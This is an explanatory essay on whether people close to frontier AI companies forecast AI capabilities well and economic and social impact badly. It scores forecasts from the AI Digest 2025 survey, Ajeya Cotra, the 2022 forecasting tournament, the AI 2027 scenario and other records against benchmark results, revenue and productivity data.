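# Do AI insiders forecast capabilities well and social impact badly?

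## What does the claim say, and who counts as an insider?

AI systems have improved about as fast as enthusiasts predicted, while most economic statistics have moved little. This contrast underlies a common view that people at or near the leading AI companies judge well what AI will be able to do but expect it to change work, the economy and institutions far too soon. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2025) expressed much of this view in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing that the abilities of AI models grow about as fast as people with short timelines expect, but that the models become "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". People with short timelines expect AI to match human workers within a few years.

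On capabilities, "about as fast" is slightly too strong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the technology had gone "about as I expected", give or take a year or two. He was judging his own forecasts from memory. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, put its numbers in writing beforehand. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities were advancing at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

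The economic side of the contrast is easiest to see in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. In the United States it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The economist Jason Furman puts the average since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT, at the same 2.1%. He told Feng Difan (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total over that period. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annualised 3.6% according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but one quarter is a poor guide to a trend. Four economists at the US Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describe the same split in *Artificial Intelligence and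 the U.S. Economy*. They cite the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. But they judge AI's effects on jobs and aggregate productivity to be small so far, and think most of the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI spread. They do see some effect on early-career workers, and enough pressure on memory chip and software prices to raise headline inflation.

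### From capability to effect

A new capability changes little outside the laboratory until someone builds a product around it, people start using the product and organisations adapt their work to it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a "normal technology", distinguish four stages in this process. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also gives each stage its own kind of measurement. The table below does the same, using software development as an example.

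| Stage | What happens | How researchers measure it | In software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model becomes able to do a task | Benchmarks, which are standard tests; length of task a model can finish | A model fixes a fault that would take an engineer a day |
| Product | A company turns the model into a tool | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the tool | A coding assistant goes on sale |
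| Adoption | People and firms use the tool | Surveys of how many use it and how intensively | Developers hand it a share of their daily work |
| Reorganised work | Firms change roles, procedures and staffing | Output and hiring inside firms | Teams write less code and review more |
| Aggregate or institutional effect | The economy, the law or public life changes | Productivity, employment and GDP statistics; statutes | Output per hour rises across the industry |

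Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve point out that a measure of which tasks a model can finish doesn't show whether using it is worth the money. A firm pays each time it runs the model. It also pays once to fit the model into its systems, and outsiders can hardly observe that cost. They add that a 10% improvement on one task may bring a firm much less than 10% if the bottleneck is elsewhere in the process. In July, Fortune (2026) gave the example that two people still have to schedule and attend a meeting, however fast AI drafts and analyses.

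### Leaders, employees and close observers

Insiders are the leaders, employees and close observers of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Their forecasts reach the public by different routes.

Leaders such as Amodei forecast in interviews and essays, on subjects they choose. Their investments also imply forecasts, because a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, and a company must commit before it knows what its customers will pay. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reasoning in February. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could pass $1 trillion by the time new data centres opened. But if he bought computing power on that scale and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He said that being wrong about the growth rate by a single year would also be ruinous. So he buys less computing power than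 the fast forecast would justify. The date by which a leader thinks something is possible, or even likely, can therefore be much earlier than the date he would risk the company on.

Employees rarely publish forecasts, and the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited staff from the organisations behind frontier models and kept their answers separate from those of economists, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). An employee may have used models that nobody outside the organisation has seen, but may have no special knowledge of how a hospital buys software.

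Close observers follow the laboratories but don't necessarily work at one. They include safety researchers, specialist forecasters and scenario writers such as the *AI 2027* team. Epoch AI, a research group, described the 421 respondents to a survey about AI progress in 2025, most of whom the organisers had reached through X and a newsletter. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents are well-informed enthusiasts, many of them junior, so their answers are weak evidence of what chief executives know.

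Evidence about one group therefore does not carry over to another. If newsletter readers extend public benchmark trends correctly, that shows the trends were predictable from outside, but it has little bearing on a chief executive's date for mass unemployment. A chief executive's failed prediction also doesn't discredit the staff, who may never have believed it. A survey median limits the effect of extreme answers, while a leader's public statement is one person's view and may be extreme. Gizmodo reported, for example, that large technology companies describe superintelligent AI as in sight, while most experts in a Forecasting Research Institute survey did not expect it by the end of the decade.

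People within a group also disagree. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. The two could make similar forecasts of next year's test scores, because much of their disagreement is about how far those scores indicate progress towards machines that can do everything people do.

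### Three claims in one

The common view bundles three claims together, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One part of the claim is that insiders forecast capabilities accurately. Evidence against this would include large misses on scored questions, consistent errors in one direction, and forecasts no more accurate than a straight-line extrapolation of the recent trend. Accuracy has to be judged against a baseline of this kind, because an error of ten percentage points is respectable on a test where scores rose by fifty points that year but poor on one where they rose by five.

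A separate claim is that insiders' impact forecasts come too early. An impact forecast is a prediction of what AI will change in the world, such as revenue, jobs or laws. Calling these forecasts "too early" alleges bias, meaning error that runs mostly in one direction. A forecaster who is three years early on one question and three years late on the next is inaccurate but unbiased. A few forecasts that came too early are therefore weak evidence of bias, particularly if someone collected them because they were early. Effects that arrived on time or ahead of the forecast would count against the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor make the claim without much qualification, writing that the AI community "consistently overestimates the real-world impact of the technology" because it relies so heavily on benchmarks. The 2025 survey complicates this, since its respondents overestimated public concern about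 AI and underestimated AI revenue.

The strongest version of the claim is that insiders forecast impact worse than outsiders do. Testing it requires forecasts from both groups on the same questions, made at about the same time. If the insiders scored as well as economists or superforecasters, the claim would be false, even if every insider had been too early. Suppose an insider expects some effect in 2027, an economist expects it in 2040, and it arrives in 2031. The insider was four years early, but the economist was nine years late, so a reader who saw only the insider's forecast could wrongly conclude that the economist was more reliable.

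### Splitting the error in a date

Karger and colleagues observe that economic forecasts about AI are "unavoidably, joint forecasts" about what the systems will be able to do and how the technology will spread. For a forecast of when something will happen, a simple identity expresses the point:

**effect date = capability date + diffusion lag**

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's arrival and a specified, measurable effect of it. The date of the effect is the arrival date plus the lag, so the error in a forecast of that date is the sum of the errors in the arrival date and the lag.

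In an invented example, an insider predicts that AI will be able to keep a small firm's accounts unaided in 2026, and that one year later, in 2027, half of all small firms will have stopped paying a bookkeeper. The capability actually arrives in 2027, and the effect follows six years later, in 2033.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability date | 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| Diffusion lag | 1 year | 6 years | 5 years |
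| Effect date | 2027 | 2033 | 6 years |

The insider was nearly right about when the technology would arrive but badly wrong about how quickly firms would adopt it. Someone who saw only the six-year miss could not distinguish this from the opposite case, in which the technology came five years late and firms adopted it almost on schedule. Errors can also cancel out. If a capability arrives two years early but takes two years longer than expected to spread, the forecast date will be correct even though both estimates were wrong.

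How the error divides between capability and lag depends on what counts as having the capability. Patel thinks slow diffusion is "cope" that people use to gloss over abilities the models still lack. He argues that a system that worked like a skilled employee would be easier to take on than a new hire. Amodei, in their interview, answered that the delay is real, and that even a tool as easy to install as Anthropic's coding assistant has to get through a large company's legal and security checks. Suppose Patel is right about the bookkeeping software, and that until 2031 it handled textbook accounts but made a mess of real ones. The capability error becomes five years and the lag error one, though the total is still six. Karger and colleagues used a strict standard, counting a capability as achieved only when an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as humans do today. A looser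 standard would count some of the same delay as lag.

Their survey also separates capabilities from social impact by asking for conditional forecasts. Respondents estimated economic growth and employment assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario. Within a scenario, everyone assumes the same capabilities, so differences between their forecasts concern the effects.

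### Why "impact" has no single measure

The identity works only for a specific effect, and "AI will transform the economy" does not specify one. The effects people usually have in mind change at different speeds. Revenue can grow very fast. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's went from $100 million to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But revenue measures what customers pay, and they may pay for AI long before they work out how to benefit from it.

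Estimates of AI use depend heavily on what is counted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) still described adoption among US firms as widespread but shallow. The executives surveyed also perceived larger productivity gains than the measurements showed.

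Productivity figures also have faults. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in prices can distort measured output. Early signs in the job market point to slower hiring of young people rather than layoffs, which a forecaster who watches only the overall unemployment rate could miss. Law follows a political timetable, so a legislature may act on fear or hope before a technology has any measurable economic effect, or ignore the technology for decades after it does.

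Even GDP can be a misleading measure of AI's impact. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". A prediction that AI would raise GDP would therefore already have come true, but mostly because of spending on equipment and buildings and extra spending by shareholders who felt richer.

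### How to score a forecast

For anyone to be able to score a forecast, it must name an outcome, a deadline and a source that will settle what happened. The settled outcome is called the resolution. For a number or a date, the simplest score is the distance between the forecast and the resolution. For a probability, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if it happened and 0.49 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question earns 0.25. The AI Futures Project instead scores how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. A multiplier of 1 means that events are moving at the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. This allows a provisional grade before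 the final date.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on its wording. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. He says that this came true at Anthropic and among many of its customers, and that people misheard it as a prediction that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary. The claim about code is much narrower, but it is still hard to score without knowing whose code he meant. A question can also become impossible to answer after it is asked. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people, but OpenAI dropped that category during the year and the organisers had to leave the question unresolved.

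To avoid such trouble, forecasters prefer narrow questions with clear answers, and AI benchmarks supply many of them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such answers may mean little. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which it defined by performance on exam questions. The preference also skews the evidence toward capabilities, because capability forecasts are much easier to score than forecasts about society, and more of them have been resolved.

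Many predictions about society have not reached their deadlines. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, so nobody can mark the prediction wrong before 2030. Leaving open predictions out of the count makes forecasters look too accurate, because a prediction can come true at any time but can fail only at its deadline. For example, if ten predictions each have five years to run and five will eventually come true, two might have come true after two years, and none would have failed. Counting only the settled predictions would then give a perfect record, while counting the open ones as misses would give two right out of ten.

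## When forecasters close to AI were scored, what did they get right?

The most useful scored record covers close observers rather than leaders or employees. At the end of 2024, amid debate over whether AI progress had stalled, the website AI Digest invited its followers to forecast the coming year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists eleven questions with a deadline of 31 December 2025. Five covered benchmark scores, four covered the danger ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, one covered revenue, and one covered public concern about technology. Most of the 421 respondents were junior enthusiasts. According to Epoch AI, three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If closeness to AI makes people expect too much too early, this group's forecasts should show it.

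The table lists the seven questions with numerical answers. The last column shows the change the median respondent expected as a percentage of the change that happened. A figure of 100% means the forecast got the pace right, a lower figure means it was too slow, and a higher figure means it was too fast.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected change as share of actual change |
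|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
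| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | about 660% |

### Benchmarks

The median respondent got the pace right to within about a quarter on four of the five benchmarks, all but Cybench. Some respondents wrote that the Cybench tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The organisers had also supplied a starting value that was too low. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that OpenAI's o1 model had already scored 45% in a US government institute's test.

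The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low, and o3 immediately exceeded it. Forecasts made afterwards were roughly 10 points too high. These errors largely cancelled in the combined median, so the closeness of 40% to 40.7% is weak evidence of how well anyone understood the benchmark.

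Small differences on the other tests don't mean much either. The RE-Bench outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%.

The respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies tune their models for this test and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is slightly puzzled that scores stopped near 81%, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

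The respondents' long-run expectations made little difference to their scores. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the gap could easily be due to chance. This weakens the case for 2030, the respondents' median date for human-level machines, based on their benchmark forecasts being about right. The same reasoning would support later dates too, because people who held them forecast the benchmarks just as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions the inference to 2030 as the naive reading of the survey.

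### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas under its framework for dangerous capabilities. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
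| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Forecasts on the three settled questions had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to devise a novel threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents did not expect that to happen so soon.

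Epoch AI groups these questions with the survey's questions about society, but they are better read as capability forecasts that also depend on a company's decision. A rating rises when a model can do something and the company decides to report it, whether or not an attack happens. Here too, the forecasters' large error was expecting too little. Deciding the outcome also took some judgement. In May 2025 the organisers planned to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed the category, but they eventually counted it as a yes.

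### The revenue miss

The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The outcome was nearly double that. The forecast was too low partly because the survey organisers gave respondents an outdated starting total of $4.7 billion. They had added the latest public figures, which were $3.6 billion for OpenAI, from August 2024, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, so a better starting total would have been $6.4 billion.

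The effect of this error depends on how people made their forecasts. Anyone who multiplied the supplied total by a growth rate would have given a higher forecast if the total had been correct. Epoch AI read the respondents' written reasons and found that many extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. The upper end of that range gives $19.2 billion from the corrected total. The median forecast implies slightly faster growth, a factor of 3.4, which gives $21.8 billion.

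| | Starting revenue | Growth factor | End of 2025 | Below the outcome by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | $4.7 billion | 3.4 | $16 billion | 47% |
| Corrected start, growth from written reasons | $6.4 billion | 3 | $19.2 billion | 37% |
| Corrected start, growth implied by the median | $6.4 billion | 3.4 | $21.8 billion | 28% |
| Outcome | $6.4 billion | 4.8 | $30.4 billion | |

The outdated figure accounts for between a fifth and two-fifths of the miss, and the rest is growth respondents did not foresee. Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be much lower. Of the 33 written reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year, while the others were too vague to tell. Confusion probably played a small part, since people were multiplying annualised figures.

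The respondents were also overconfident. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, the lowest share of any question. All of those ranges were for the same surprising year, however, so the misses are closer to one error than to dozens of independent ones.

Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that models became useful faster than even people with short timelines had predicted. That reading is fair only if usefulness is measured by what customers will pay for.

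### Public concern

The last question used Gallup's monthly poll, which asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. The poll has no separate category for AI, so the organisers used "advancement of computers/technology". Respondents expected the share of Americans naming it to jump to 2%, but it barely moved. A few had forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and fears about safety would alarm the public.

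In absolute terms, the median forecast was too high by less than one and a half percentage points, and Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number. But critics of technologists would expect an overestimate, since someone who thinks about AI all day can easily overrate how much other people think about it. The poll also sets a high bar, because a person may worry a good deal about AI and still name another problem, such as inflation.

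### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, which measures what AI models can do, came third in the 2025 survey. In a review of her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had been too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 appeared. She had also expected more public concern. She "completely bombed" on revenue, where her forecast of about $17 billion was too low. She called the combination "the reverse of the conventional wisdom" that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. She too had started from the outdated revenue figure. Applying her growth factor to $6.4 billion instead would have given about $24 billion.

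In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year, most with a range. Three can be compared with later figures.

| Quantity | Level in January | Her median for the end of 2026 | Her 20th to 80th percentiles | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given | 174 in November |
| METR 50% time horizon | about 5 hours | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | about 12 hours in February, with later models hard to measure |
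| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion to $300 billion | about $131 billion without xAI |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale. Cotra roughly extended its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 169, the level she had forecast, and Epoch AI then put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026. She slightly underestimated the index's growth, expecting 15 points for the whole year when it has already risen 20 since her forecast.

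METR's time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. It had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. Experts and superforecasters polled that spring for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected less, forecasting 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year, though on a stricter measure that requires 80% success.

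Cotra is probably right that 24 hours was too low, but METR's test can hardly confirm it. The test had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the margin of error on its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra expected METR to struggle to write harder tasks quickly enough to keep up. The January forecasting question may never get a precise answer, because the models have become too capable for the test to measure accurately.

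Revenue has already passed Cotra's median forecast. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) gives a figure of about $81 billion for the end of October, taken from Anthropic's stock market filing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI at about $50 billion at the end of November. The sum of these two figures is 4.3 times the total for all three companies a year earlier, while Cotra's median implied 3.6 times. Her forecast was again too low, but by about 16% of the outcome so far instead of nearly half, and the result is well inside her range.

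That sum combines revenue figures calculated in two different ways. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's $50 billion becomes about $70 billion and the total about $151 billion. Using OpenAI's method for both companies would lower the total. If it reduced Anthropic's figure by the same proportion as OpenAI's, which is only a guess, the total would be about $108 billion, almost exactly what Cotra forecast.

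Annualising also makes a fast-growing company's revenue look larger. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the latest 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. Its reported revenue for the quarter to September was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year. Even with that lower figure, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is above $110 billion.

OpenAI was less successful than Cotra at forecasting its own sales. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the company expected to reach $70 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. To get there, it would now need to grow by 40% in December. Its revenue has been flat for two months and is 20% below what it had hoped for by this point, which people at the company blame largely on the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI sees its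 own orders before anyone else does, yet it expected too much just three months ahead. Anthropic was more careful and warned in its filing that growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra also named ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged progress on the tasks as of 13 August, leaving much of the checking to two AI models.

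| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Done "in spirit" |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match top players at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
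| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

AI progress exceeded forecasts most in mathematics. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. By August, AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples that computer proof checkers had verified. Cotra hesitated over the publishable paper only because some people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September leaves little doubt about the mathematics itself.

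She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count suggests a smaller gap. Her probabilities implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, and by mid-August it had managed about three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Overall, she predicted slightly slower progress than occurred, with most of the surprise in one field.

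Planning the party and the wedding is ordinary work with no obvious intellectual difficulty, but an agent has to deal with caterers, chase replies and stay within a budget without a person catching its mistakes. Cotra thought every component needed for the birthday party seemed to exist already, yet she could find no clear case of an AI doing the whole job. She also pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. Forecasts about such tasks will tend to make AI look closer to being useful in practice than it is.

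### The 2022 tournament

Most of the forecasts discussed so far looked only a year ahead, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a longer period. Between June and October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

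Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities they gave with what happened.

| AI outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
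| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, though they still gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. Superforecasters did better on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

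Six questions are too few to show that experts know what a technology will be able to do but overestimate how fast people will deploy it. The four AI results are not independent, since they all reflect the same wave of progress in language models, and only two questions, on carbon and hydrogen, concerned deployment. The AI experts and the climate experts were also different people, so the comparison doesn't show that the same group forecast capability well and deployment badly.

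Optimism about progress is a simpler explanation that fits equally well. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which helped their accuracy on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt it on climate technology, where progress was slow. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same AI experts about both capabilities and deployment.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and rare events that don't happen, which many of the questions concerned. Even so, expertise helped less than one might expect. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but the result still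 wasn't clearly better than extending the trend.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Someone who predicted the Olympiad result has earned some trust on next year's benchmarks, but the tournament results give no reason to prefer that person's estimate of the risk to humanity.

### AI 2027 and other self-graded records

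The *AI 2027* scenario is a harder test than a list of separate questions because its writers, the AI Futures Project, had to commit to a connected story with dates. They calculated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging first within categories such as compute (the computing power used for AI) and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

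The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The writers also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research when the scenario began, which put progress well behind that prediction. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

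The grade had risen by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because the writers had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They called public attention to AI "our biggest predictive error". The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, though they believed people were paying much more attention than a year earlier and wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They also acknowledged that they were wrong about China, where they had expected the government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and make computing power a high priority. Their account of programming in early 2026 was much more accurate.

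In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue is already almost 50% higher than that, but the company went public in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. One of the graders had already warned on Second Thoughts that combining revenue and valuation into one score hid that revenue was ahead of the scenario.

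People who grade their own scenario make many small judgments, so outside checks are useful. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and only four as behind. Most of the others were just emerging or not yet testable. This count gives easy predictions the same weight as hard ones, and some were very easy. For example, the scenario's writers admit that their description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

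*Situational Awareness, a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) applies a similar method to a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted human-level AI by 2027. Of the essay's eight main predictions, three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. The wrong prediction, that freely available models would fade, was about the industry rather than what AI can do.

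The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. Its writers make about ten predictions each year and grade them the next. Of 69 forecasts made between 2018 and 2025, they counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The forecasts did not include probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a hit rate of about half reflects poor judgement or bold predictions.

### Which way the errors ran

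Capability forecasts have not consistently erred in one direction. Forecasts made in 2022, even by experts, predicted far slower progress than occurred. Those made around the end of 2024 were close on average, while *AI 2027*, written a few months later, predicted somewhat too much progress. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts again predicted too little. Forecasters seem to have corrected for one surprise just before the next, as the respondents did with FrontierMath when o3 appeared.

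Impact forecasts were less accurate in the 2025 survey, where the forecasts for revenue and public concern had the largest errors relative to the actual change. But revenue was not much worse than the worst benchmark, as the median respondent foresaw 44% of the rise in revenue and 57% of the rise on Cybench. More importantly, the forecasts were much too low for revenue and too high for public concern. A general tendency to expect effects too soon would have made the revenue forecasts too high as well.

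Most of the impacts that were forecast too early were other people's responses to AI. Voters did not name it as the country's main problem, the Chinese government did not reorganise its industry around it, and investors valued the leading company at less than in the scenario. Forecasters repeatedly underestimated how much customers would pay, until OpenAI overestimated its own sales in late 2026. None of the eleven survey questions covered employment, productivity or how organisations work, so the effects central to the common view were not scored.

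Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer. That is plausible for public concern, where the share had stayed around or below half a percent. It explains less about the revenue forecasts, because revenue had a steep, well-known trend. Many respondents extended that trend by projecting two- to threefold annual growth, but the companies' revenue grew almost fivefold.

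## Do AI company employees expect faster change than economists do?

The 2025 survey reached mostly newsletter readers and followers of its organisers, so it can't show whether people who work at AI companies expect faster change than economists do. Comparing the two groups requires asking them the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this through a panel that answers new questions every month and a much longer survey about the American economy.

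### The monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the panel's first three surveys, which drew on 339 experts. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, divides them into 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

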